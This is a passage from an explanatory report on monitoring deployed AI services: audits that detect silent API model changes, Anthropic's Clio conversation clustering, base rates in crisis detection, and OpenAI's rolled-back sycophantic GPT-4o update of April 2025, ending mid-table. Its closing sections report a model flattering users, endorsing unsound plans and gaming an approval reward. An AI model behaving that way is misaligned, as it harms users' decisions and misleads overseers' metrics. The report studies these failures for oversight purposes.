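
If both sets come from the same model, answers are about as similar across the sets as within them, and the MMD is close to zero. Formally, the similarity rule represents each answer as a list of features, and the MMD is the squared distance between the two sets' average features.

Suppose the online shop from the first section asks its assistant ten times in March whether a leaking kettle qualifies for a refund, and gets eight yeses and two noes. In June it asks again and gets four yeses and six noes. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they agree and 0 if they don't.

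| Pairs compared | Number of pairs | Pairs that agree | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| March with March | 45 | 29 | 0.64 |
| June with June | 45 | 21 | 0.47 |
| March with June | 100 | 44 | 0.44 |

The MMD is 0.64 + 0.47 − 2 × 0.44 = 0.23. A *permutation test* checks whether chance could easily produce a value this large. The tester mixes all 20 answers, deals them at random into two groups of ten, calculates the MMD again, and repeats this many times. If the assistant hasn't changed, the real division into March and June should look like any random one. Here about 17% of the random divisions give an MMD of 0.23 or more, so a fall from eight yeses to four could easily be chance. With 20 answers a month in the same proportions, the share of random divisions with an MMD at least as large as the real one drops to 2%. Testers commonly report a change when this share is below 5%. This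 limit, the *significance level*, is the rate of false alarms they accept.

For longer texts, Gao and colleagues compare two answers position by position and count the matches. They tried this on open models they had altered, for example by *quantisation*, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory and money. With 25 prompts and ten answers to each, the test had a median *power* of 77%, so it would typically detect such a change about three times in four. It detected the mildest form of quantisation much less often.

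They then tested 31 commercial endpoints in the summer of 2024, where an endpoint is one model as offered by one host. Nine companies were selling access to four versions of Llama. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the researchers could run the original models themselves and compare. Eleven of the 31 endpoints gave answers that differed from the original's. This is unlikely to be chance, because the researchers used a 1% significance level, repeated each test ten times, and failed an endpoint only if at least half of the repeats found a difference. Each audit cost less than $1.

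All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and one was about as far from the original Llama as GPT-3.5 is. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Percy Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and says that no host received the results before publication. The code and much of the data are public, so others can check the results.

Answers can differ without being worse. In a comparison of endpoints on programming problems, the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the difference between output distributions, explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. The audit also required access to the original model. Outsiders don't have that access for a closed model such as GPT-4, so they can only compare the service's answers with its past ones.

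### Cheaper audits

Later methods need far fewer or far shorter answers. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) calls the service only once per prompt. According to *DiFR* (2025), the tester also generates about 100 answers on a trusted local copy and ranks the service's answer among them by the copy's own probabilities. If the two models are the same, every rank is equally likely. The prompts look like ordinary user questions, which makes it harder for a dishonest host to recognise the test and route it to the genuine model.

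Another approach is to examine probabilities instead of text. A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every possible next token before choosing one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record its log probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so they average several and apply a permutation test. They compared this method with two others on 290 slightly altered copies of open models, using the AUROC, the accuracy measure from the sepsis studies.

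| Method | AUROC | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.88 | $332 |
| MMD test by Gao and colleagues | 0.67 | $146 |
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.92 | $0.14 |

The main drawback of relying on log probabilities is that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, return them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for them by using *border inputs*. With the random element of word choice turned off, a model normally gives the same first token every time. Border inputs are the few for which two tokens are almost exactly tied, so tiny numerical fluctuations on the servers determine which one appears. A slight change to the model breaks the tie, and one of the two tokens disappears from the answers. The researchers look for border inputs by trying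 random prompts three times each, then check a handful of the border inputs regularly.

Monitoring 53 endpoints this way for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms that one of them occurred on 29 January, when the company redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different, larger one. Such confirmation is rare, and it shows that the method can detect a real replacement. The other seven changes lack direct confirmation.

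Some services also sell access to a model they may not be running. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appear in 187 academic papers, often from countries where the official API is unavailable. They tested 24 endpoints from three of them, and 11 failed a *fingerprint* check, which compares a service's answers with those of known models. On medical exam questions, one Google model scored 84% through the official API and about 37% through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues note that a failed check suggests that the model was swapped but does not prove it, and that an endpoint may pass one week and fail the next.

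### Eighteen false alarms a year

Cheap tests can be run often, but frequent testing produces more false alarms. A daily test at the 5% level gives about 18 false alarms a year (365 × 0.05) when nothing has changed, and an hourly test gives 438. If the results are independent, the expected time to the first false alarm is 20 days for a daily test. *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (2025) calls this expected time the *average run length*. Test results often aren't independent, because testers tend to reuse one baseline. If that baseline is unusual, false alarms can occur several days in a row and look like a real change.

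The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold, but it makes the test less sensitive. The table assumes a one-sided test with normally distributed results, and a real change that the test would catch on 80% of days at the 5% level.

| Significance level | False alarms a year | Chance of catching the change on a given day | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 18 | 80% | 1.3 days |
| 1% | 4 | 56% | 1.8 days |
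| 0.1% | 0.4 | 27% | 3.7 days |
| 0.014% | 0.05 | 12% | 8 days |

The last row divides 5% by 365, which keeps the risk of any false alarm during the year at about 5%. The test still catches a lasting change of this size in about a week, but it will probably miss a fault that lasts one day. The tester can restore the 80% chance of catching the change on a given day by collecting about three times as many answers each day. A subtler change, which the test would catch on only one day in four at the 5% level, takes almost nine months on average to detect at the strictest level.

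This correction also requires knowing the number of tests in advance, but open-ended monitoring has no fixed number, as *Sequential Control of False Positives in Online Change Point Detection* (2026) notes. Sequential tests solve this problem. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (2024) explains them as betting. The tester starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the service has changed, at odds that would be fair if it hadn't. If the service hasn't changed, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most one in 20. The tester can therefore check the results every day, raise the alarm at $20, and keep the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

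*Who Drifted* (2026) compared a conventional rolling test with a sequential test on two sets of data in which a second model grades the answers. The rolling test raised false alarms on 75% and 67% of the streams in which nothing had changed. The sequential test did so on 3%, and still caught between 83% and 100% of the planted changes.

The large audits use rougher rules. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues reported a change only when the test result was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also above a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes on 189 endpoints over more than four months, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. In the border-input study, a change had to last at least four days to count. These rules probably keep false alarms rare, but they miss small and brief changes, and nobody outside the hosts knows how many.

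### Dated versions and moving names

A deployer can avoid some surprises by requesting a *dated version* (or snapshot), which is supposed to refer to one fixed model. This is called *pinning*. An *alias* is a general name, such as "gpt-5", that the developer can point at a newer model at any time. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" has been available since May 2024 and has referred to several different models.

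*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the documentation of nine developers. All nine offered dated or numbered model versions, but only five explained in their product documentation how to pin one, and only two published a central list of which version each alias currently refers to. None published enough for an outsider to verify that the model answering requests is the one described in the developer's safety report.

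Pinning lets a deployer decide when to change models. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that deployers run their own compatibility tests on each update and block any that fail. This works only when the deployer can decline the update. The same paper cites the fall in GPT-4's runnable code from 52% to 10% as a change "without any version change", but Chen and colleagues had compared two separately dated versions. A deployer who had pinned the March version would have kept the old behaviour until OpenAI retired that version, though at the time OpenAI maintained old versions for only a few months.

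Pinning a model's name also doesn't fix everything that shapes an answer. The host can edit a system prompt, replace a safety filter or send requests to different servers without changing the model. *Opaque Epistemic Mediation* (2026) measured how strongly xAI's Grok 4 endorsed a piece of ethnonationalist pseudo-science. In October 2025, its scores on Grok's website ranged from 10 to 92, with an average of 33. Two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, although xAI had documented no new version. The average score through the API was 25 both times, so a test of the API would have missed the change that the website's users saw.

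Hosts have ordinary reasons to change a service without notice. They replace hardware and software, block newly discovered ways around a model's safeguards, and save money by serving quantised copies. Some changes are accidents that the host hasn't noticed, as Anthropic reported of its misrouted requests in 2025. Announcing a change can prompt customers to re-test their products and may show attackers which weakness the host has just fixed. A host risks little by staying silent as long as customers can't detect the change.

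Some developers' rules make changes in a model harder to detect, whatever the rules' purpose. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine developers had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage outside evaluation. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, so one-token tests through that gateway stopped working. The requirement did not apply to OpenAI's own API.

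### What the answers cannot show

An outside test can't identify the cause of a change. The answers may shift in the same way whether the host has retrained the model, edited the system prompt, installed new chips or misrouted some requests. If a second model grades the answers, that model may have changed instead. Like the population stability index, the most sensitive tests can detect a change without showing whether it matters in practice. For example, a different response to the letter "x" doesn't show whether the assistant now refuses more refunds.

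Users may be affected even when a test finds no problem. The tester's requests may all reach healthy servers while some customers' requests reach faulty ones, and a fixed list of prompts covers only a tiny part of what people ask.

Only the host has the deployment records that could show what caused an apparent change. In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues wrote to several of the hosts whose endpoints appeared to have changed and asked what had happened. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

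## Finding patterns in private conversations: Anthropic's Clio

Outside testers choose their own questions, so they learn little about what millions of other people ask a chatbot or how it answers them. The developer stores many of those conversations, but its staff can't read millions of chats, many of which contain medical details or business secrets, and a keyword search finds only what someone has already thought to look for. Anthropic built a tool called Clio that avoids some of these problems by having its chatbot, Claude, read the conversations and showing staff only descriptions of large groups of similar ones. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works and what Anthropic found with it. Anthropic now calls the tool Anthropic Insights.

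### From single chats to clusters

Clio starts with a random sample of conversations. A small, cheap Claude model reads each one and answers a fixed question about it, such as what the user wants the assistant to do. It is instructed to use at most two sentences and to leave out names, places and other identifying details. Each extracted attribute is called a *facet*. Ordinary code computes simpler facets, such as the number of messages.

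A second program turns each summary into an *embedding*, a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. Summaries with similar meanings get similar lists, even if they have few words in common. Clio then groups the embeddings using *k-means*, a standard method that starts by placing k centres among them. The method assigns each embedding to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps its values of k secret because they could reveal how much coordinated traffic would go unnoticed.

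A larger Claude model names each group, or *cluster*, and describes it in two sentences. It receives 50 summaries from inside the cluster and the 50 nearest from outside, so that it can identify what sets the cluster apart. Clio discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts, so even a thousand chats from one account are discarded. Another model then checks the descriptions and removes any that contain private information. Private information here includes anything that points to a village of 100 people or a business of 15.

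Thousands of clusters can remain, so Claude sorts them into broader categories, then sorts those into even broader ones. This example comes from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations.

| Stage | Content |
|---|---|
| Conversation | A request for a caption for a video on why small local businesses should use video marketing |
| Summary | The user wants a social media caption about the benefits of digital marketing for small businesses |
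| Cluster | Create engaging social media captions for diverse topics |
| Broader category | Create and optimize diverse social media content across platforms |
| Top category | Develop digital marketing strategies and content for diverse business needs |

Clio can find topics that nobody named in advance. If the online shop's customers discovered that the word "dangerous" gets them a quick refund, their messages might form a cluster that an employee would notice. But the method loses detail at every stage. In the example, "video marketing" became "digital marketing" in the summary, and "dangerous" could disappear in the same way. A word search would still find it, but only if someone already suspected that word.

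### Accuracy and cost

To test Clio, Anthropic generated 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on topics from 20 known categories. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right category, compared with 5% expected from random guessing. Accuracy was 84% on a second set about harmful topics. Tamkin and colleagues attribute part of the difference to Claude's evasiveness, which affected both the analysis and the quality of the artificial chats.

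These scores are weaker evidence than they appear that Clio can discover unknown patterns, because the researchers had given it the correct top-level categories and it only had to sort its own clusters into them. When Clio also had to create the categories, most were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics ended up under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues", where an analyst interested in politics might never look.

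Staff also checked the summaries of 200 real conversations and found 96% of them accurate. Most of the errors were omissions in long chats that covered several topics. A separate check found that about 3% of conversations did not clearly belong in the clusters where Clio had put them.

A language model audited a sample of 5,000 conversations for private information. It found some in about 10% of the raw chats, 1.5% of the summaries and none of the cluster descriptions. The auditor was right on 98% of 1,237 test examples.

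Anthropic estimated that analysing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, of which $45 is for reading them. At that rate, analysing a million would cost about $490, so a developer could easily afford to repeat the analysis every week.

### A spam network that broke no rule in any single chat

In one cluster, many different accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. Bloggers and shop owners often ask for such keywords, and none of these conversations broke Anthropic's rules. A member of Anthropic's staff explained in Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats* that the pattern became suspicious only because so many accounts were doing the same thing for free. Anthropic investigated the accounts, concluded that they were being used together to produce spam, and removed them.

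Clio also led staff to a group of accounts that used the same elaborate prompt for sexual role-play, and to others that were reselling access to Claude. Several of these schemes varied their wording enough to evade simple text matching. These cases are good evidence that clustering can reveal behaviour invisible in single conversations. But Anthropic had a direct interest in finding them, since the spam network was using its computers without paying. Tamkin and colleagues give no dates for the network, so it is unknown how long it ran before it was detected.

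The privacy protections described above apply to research. In safety investigations, Anthropic turns off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check, and authorised staff can trace a cluster back to individual accounts. A few designated employees can then read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. Anthropic says it does not automatically ban anyone because of a cluster. It ran such investigations after its October 2024 release of a model that could operate a computer, and again before that year's US elections, because it did not know what problems to expect.

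Clio also helped Anthropic find errors in its *classifiers*, the programs that flag harmful conversations. A Claude model rated how concerning each conversation was, and the researchers compared the average rating in each cluster with the share that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71). Where they disagreed, the classifiers had often flagged harmless requests for help with CVs or with the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Claude's ratings matched human ones fairly well in a check of 200 conversations, but comparing Claude with the classifiers can't reveal mistakes that both make.

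### Agents, judgement and outside researchers

Anthropic has since used the same approach to study agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions through Anthropic's public API and its programming agent, Claude Code. According to the newsletter Latent Space, Claude Code's longest stretches of autonomous work grew from 25 minutes in September to over 45 in January. They then became shorter for a time, while the number of users suddenly doubled. The new users may have set shorter tasks, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the agent got worse. A later Anthropic study uses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people to examine whether people without programming experience can direct complex technical work.

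Harm to users' judgement is harder to study. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) distinguishes several ways a chatbot could cause it. In *reality distortion*, the assistant might, for example, endorse a conspiracy theory or invent a statistic, which the user may then build on. In *value judgment distortion*, the assistant gives confident moral verdicts instead of helping users work out what they value.

Recognising these patterns takes much more interpretation than recognising a request for a caption. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) points out that Clio's published accuracy figures apply only to topics. It also warns that if researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, Claude will find something wrong in every one. Claude may then exaggerate the problem when it names clusters, for example by calling ordinary agreement "uncritical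 sycophancy", partly because its instructions slightly favour names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. That preference helps researchers search for misuse, but it distorts counts of how often a behaviour occurs.

Cluster sizes are also a poor measure of change. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a topic that seems to have grown since last month may only have been grouped differently. Anthropic recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories to measure how common something is, and using clusters to see what those categories contain. A developer would use clusters to discover a pattern, then write a separate classifier to track it.

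The appendix accompanies Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), which reports on a pilot. Groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, designed their own studies, and each received results from about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The Stanford group found that over half of the conversations involved consequential tasks, defined as those that affect other people or are hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly do such tasks themselves. METR's sample included conversations from before and after a model release, and its early results suggest that newer models save programmers more time.

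Anthropic could review the outside researchers' work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but it had no other say in what they published. However, it chose the three groups from among those it already knew and ran the analyses itself. The researchers never saw a conversation, which made mistakes hard to catch. They tested their questions on WildChat first, but people use WildChat more than Claude for casual and creative writing, and some questions that had worked there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it suspected that the wording had misled Claude.

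### How many users show signs of a crisis?

OpenAI has used automated analysis to estimate how often much rarer kinds of conversation occur. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives these figures for October 2025.

| Possible sign | Users active in a given week | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
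| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

(The figure for users in the second row counts only explicit signs, while the one for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. Some people appear in more than one row.)

OpenAI wrote detailed guides to the signs of each problem and how the model should respond, and had outside mental-health experts review its definitions. It used these guides to measure real traffic and to build tests from especially difficult conversations. It has described the method only in outline and did not publish the detector's error rates with the estimates. It warned that the figures could change substantially as its methods and users change.

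According to the same announcement, a model update reduced undesirable responses in real traffic by 65% to 80% compared with the August version of GPT-5. Clinicians who compared responses to difficult conversations found a smaller improvement of 39% to 52%, but their comparison was with an older model, GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time. They were rating the model's responses, not the users' condition, but their disagreement suggests that ground truth is hard to establish in this area.

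OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and non-suicidal emergencies to the standard tests it runs before each release. These tests had previously covered suicide and self-harm, so a new model could have passed them even if it handled delusions worse than the previous one.

### 115,000 flags for 15,000 people

When a condition is rare, even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 15,000 of a chatbot's 10 million users (0.15%) show signs of suicidal planning. The detector has a *sensitivity* of 99%, so it flags 99% of these users, and a *specificity* of 99%, so it leaves 99% of the other users unflagged.

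| | Signs present | Signs absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14,850 | 99,850 | 114,700 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 9,885,150 | 9,885,300 |
| Total | 15,000 | 9,985,000 | 10,000,000 |

Only 13% of the flags are correct. About the same share of alerts from the first version of the Epic Sepsis Model were correct at Michigan, even though it missed far more cases, because sepsis was more than 40 times as common among the patients there as suicidal planning is here.

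Anyone who took the flags at face value would conclude that 1.147% of users were at risk, almost eight times the true figure. But if the error rates are known, the estimate can be corrected. The flagged share is made up of true and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving this for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

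The corrected rate is (0.01147 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.99 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.0015, or 0.15%. The correction recovers the total of 15,000 but can't identify which of the 114,700 flagged users were correctly flagged, so each flag is still only 13% likely to be right.

The harm from these false positives depends on what the developer does next. Showing a helpline number to 100,000 people who don't need it does little harm, but sending the police to their homes would do a lot. A second detector with the same error rates would raise the precision to about 94% if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. But two language models reading the same chat probably make many of the same mistakes, for example when a novelist asks for help with a suicidal character.

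The corrected total is also very sensitive to the assumed specificity. The same flags would give an estimate of 0.25% if the developer assumed a specificity of 99.1%, and 0.05% if it assumed 98.9%. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, reviewers would need to check about 38,000 users who show no signs.

Checking a random sample of flagged users takes less work. If reviewers check 1,000 flagged users and find 130 true cases, about 15,000 of all flagged users are true cases, give or take 2,400. But this does not show how many cases the detector missed. In the example, there is one missed case for every 66,000 unflagged users, so reading unflagged chats at random would rarely find one. Developers can plant artificial cases to measure what share the detector catches, but real people in distress may express themselves differently.

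The same arithmetic makes changes hard to detect. If the number of true cases doubled to 30,000, flags would rise by only 13%, to 129,400. A fall in specificity from 99% to 98.85% would have almost the same effect, and a new version of the chatbot or the detector could easily cause such a fall. A developer therefore has to recheck the detector whenever either changes, or it may mistake a measurement error for a real rise in cases, or a real rise for an error. Rao and colleagues list how to balance automated monitoring with human checks as an open question.

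OpenAI's figure of 0.15% may already include a correction of this kind. If it is a raw count, the detector wrongly flagged less than 0.15% of users, so its specificity must be above 99.8%.

### What the conversations leave out

Even a perfect reading of a conversation doesn't reveal what the user intends or what happens afterwards. Tamkin and colleagues note that someone can disguise the purpose of a request or spread a harmful project over several developers' models, so that no single developer sees all of it. Clio also can't show whether a user followed legal advice or whether a person in distress found help. Tamkin and colleagues recommend combining Clio with user surveys and studies of real-world effects.

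Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it is not suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse. Its failure to find a pattern is also weak evidence that none exists, since the model it uses may misinterpret sarcasm or slang, and people may try to evade it. The patterns it does find in Claude's traffic may not hold for other chatbots, which have different users and abilities.

### Privacy against records

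People tell chatbots about illnesses, debts and affairs, and companies paste in unpublished plans. Both have good reasons to want the developer to keep as little data as possible and delete it quickly. But developers need records to trace faults and misuse, and privacy controls slowed Anthropic's search for the cause of faulty answers in 2025. Users also benefit when developers find these problems, but that benefit is spread over everyone, while a leak harms the person or company whose secret gets out.

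Suppose a developer deletes chats after 30 days and a fault goes unnoticed for two months. By then the earliest faulty answers are gone, along with the normal answers that could have served as a baseline. The developer could keep Clio's clusters and counts for longer, which protects privacy much better than keeping the chats. But once the chats are deleted, nobody can extract a new facet from them, so the developer can only study the facets Clio had already extracted.

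Aggregation does not guarantee privacy either. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial medical chats they targeted. At Anthropic's request, researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the pilot's results and identified nobody. Anthropic considers an attack like CLIOPATRA's possible but far too difficult for what an attacker would gain. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the Imperial audit did not cover the kind of attacker they have in mind, and that audits should assume stronger attackers than currently seem practical.

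Some researchers would prefer a formal guarantee such as differential privacy, which sets a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the published result. *Urania* (2025) builds this into a process similar to Clio's, and *CALLIOPE* (2026) proposes private analysis without embeddings. The guarantee makes monitoring less effective, because a pattern that only a few people produce must have little effect on the output, even if it is the first sign of a serious fault.

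Anthropic excludes some conversations from the analysis. Under a *zero-retention* agreement, a developer promises not to keep a customer's conversations. Anthropic excludes far more than the conversations covered by such agreements.

| Analysis | Traffic included | Traffic excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Clio's published research, 2024 | Free and Pro users of Claude's website | Team, Enterprise, API and zero-retention customers |
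| Safety investigations, 2024 | Free and Pro users, and part of the traffic on Anthropic's own API | Some accounts, including trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements |
| Outside researchers' pilot, 2026 | Free, Pro and Max users, but for Claude Code only those who let Anthropic use their data to improve its models | Team, Enterprise and API customers |

The excluded customers include many of the deployers who build Claude into their own products. If the shop's refund assistant ran on Anthropic's API, none of its conversations would have appeared in the 2026 pilot. Under a zero-retention agreement, they could also be missing from Anthropic's safety investigations. Only the shop, which saves money each time the assistant wrongly refuses a refund, could then look for a pattern in those refusals.

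## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. A model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them even when they are wrong is called *sycophancy*. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to make impulsive decisions.

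Unlike an outside tester, OpenAI had direct access to the model, the conversations and the users' ratings. It examined the update in four ways before releasing it, and most of that evidence favoured the release.

### From Thursday to Tuesday

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Its staff watched usage data and feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, which quickly reduced the flattery. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. By Tuesday free users had the earlier version back and paying users were due to get it later that day, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

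The detection delay was therefore two or three days, compared with years for the sepsis alarm, but the flattery had probably started earlier. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that the restored version, known internally as GG, dated from late March and was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault. OpenAI didn't restore an older version because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI took about a month to detect the problem in GG, and kept the model in use after recognising it.

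OpenAI had a warning in March, when Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them in a way no person ever had. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. These users seemed delighted with the chatbot, so they were unlikely to complain or give it a bad rating. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress.

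### Four kinds of evidence before launch

| Evidence | What it could show | What it could miss | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts | Changes in maths, coding, chat and other tested behaviour | Anything without a test, including flattery | Generally good |
| Hands-on use by expert staff | An odd tone that nobody had thought to define | How common it is and how it affects users | Some testers felt that the model was slightly off |
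| Safety tests | Help for malicious users, poor answers about suicide or health | Harm to an ordinary user who likes the answer | Good |
| A/B tests with a small number of users | Whether users prefer the new version and use it more | Why they prefer it, and what happens to them later | Favourable |

In an *A/B test*, a developer gives two versions of a product to two randomly chosen groups of users and compares the results. Because the groups are random, the comparison is strong evidence of cause and effect, unlike the fall in sepsis deaths at hospitals with Epic's alarm. If the group with the new model gives more positive ratings, the new model is very probably the cause.

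OpenAI's A/B test compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' choices between two answers, and usage patterns. None of these distinguishes an answer that helped someone from one that only pleased them. The test was also not an independent check, because OpenAI had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to train the update. A model that has learned to get approval should be expected to do well on a test of approval, whether its answers are better or just more flattering.

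OpenAI's launch process did not include a specific test for sycophancy. The company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but this research was not yet part of the launch process. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

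The two accounts differ on how clear the experts' warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss the update's sycophancy. If they are right, OpenAI had a fairly specific warning before launch.

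Managers had to weigh the impressions of a few experts against favourable test results, and they chose the test results. OpenAI now calls this the wrong decision. It was easier to defend at the time, because experts can dislike a change that is good for users, and blocking every launch that made an expert uneasy would also block useful updates. But the test results did not contradict the experts, because users could like a model that flattered them.

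Willison's (2025) blog post *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, named after OpenAI's own, compares the company's account to a good report on a service outage. Unlike an outage, which shows up on a dashboard, this fault improved the figures that OpenAI was watching.

### How approval became a reward

OpenAI updates a model like GPT-4o in two steps. It first trains the model to imitate good example answers (*supervised fine-tuning*). It then uses *reinforcement learning*, in which the model writes answers to many prompts, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include measures of correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights determine how the model behaves.

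The April update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Suppose, for example, that the primary reward gives an honest objection five points more than a flattering answer, and that three separate changes each give flattery an advantage of two points. Any one change leaves honesty ahead by three points, so engineers who test the changes one at a time would see no reversal. Any two leave it ahead by one point. With all three, flattery leads by one point, and training starts to push the model towards it.

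OpenAI called this explanation its "early assessment", and its report includes no experiment that removed one change at a time. In its first, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and also mentioned adjustments to the model's default personality, which could have contributed too. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that training models for warmth raised their error rate by about 8 percentage points on ordinary questions, and by about 11 when the user also stated a belief. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that there was no evidence of a broad effect.

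Sycophancy also has sources other than approval ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces it through every saved stage of several openly documented training processes. It appears mainly during the initial training on large amounts of text and during supervised fine-tuning, before the models learn from human preferences. Earlier results conflict, according to *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026). One research team found sycophancy in models that had received only the initial training, but a later test of OpenAI's models at that stage did not reproduce the finding.

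This evidence affects who is responsible, because if users' preferences caused all sycophancy, a developer could say it was only giving people what they wanted. But the findings do not refute OpenAI's explanation, since a model can pick up a mild tendency early in training that a new reward can then make much stronger.

### When approval rises and benefit falls

*Goodhart's law*, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. Approval is a reasonable indicator of quality as long as giving better answers is the easiest way to gain it. Once a model has few ways left to improve its answers, it may gain more approval by flattering people.

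Suppose 100 people each ask a chatbot whether to go ahead with a plan, and all of them follow its advice. Sixty of the plans would make $100 each, and the other 40 would lose $200 each. Users give a thumbs-up to 80% of the answers that endorse their plan and to 50% of the answers that advise against it.

| Version of the chatbot | Sound plans endorsed | Unsound plans endorsed | Thumbs-up | Users' total gain |
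|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too critical | 30 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 59% | $3,000 |
| Accurate | 60 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 68% | $6,000 |
| Flattering | 60 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 74% | $2,000 |
| Endorses everything | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 80% | −$2,000 |

Between the first two versions, approval and benefit rise together, so a developer whose chatbot is too critical would do well to follow the ratings. After that, approval rises only if the chatbot endorses unsound plans, which leaves users worse off than if they had done nothing.

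An A/B test would favour the version that endorses everything over the accurate one. With 1,000 ratings for each version, the gap of 12 percentage points would be about six times its standard error, so chance could not plausibly explain it. Collecting more ratings would make the developer more confident in the wrong choice.

The example leaves out one possible correction. People who lose money might stop using the chatbot, and the developer would eventually see this in its usage data. OpenAI said after the rollback that it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction, which might capture some of these losses. But many users won't connect a failed plan with a conversation they had months earlier, and some of the harm falls on people who never used the chatbot.

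### An A/B test with more questions

Myra Cheng's team at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon ran experiments that resemble A/B tests but also measure users' judgement. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people each talked to a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives. The chatbot was set up either to endorse the person's actions or to disapprove of them.

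| Compared with the disapproving chatbot | Effect of the flattering one |
|---|---|
| Rating of the answers' quality | 9% higher |
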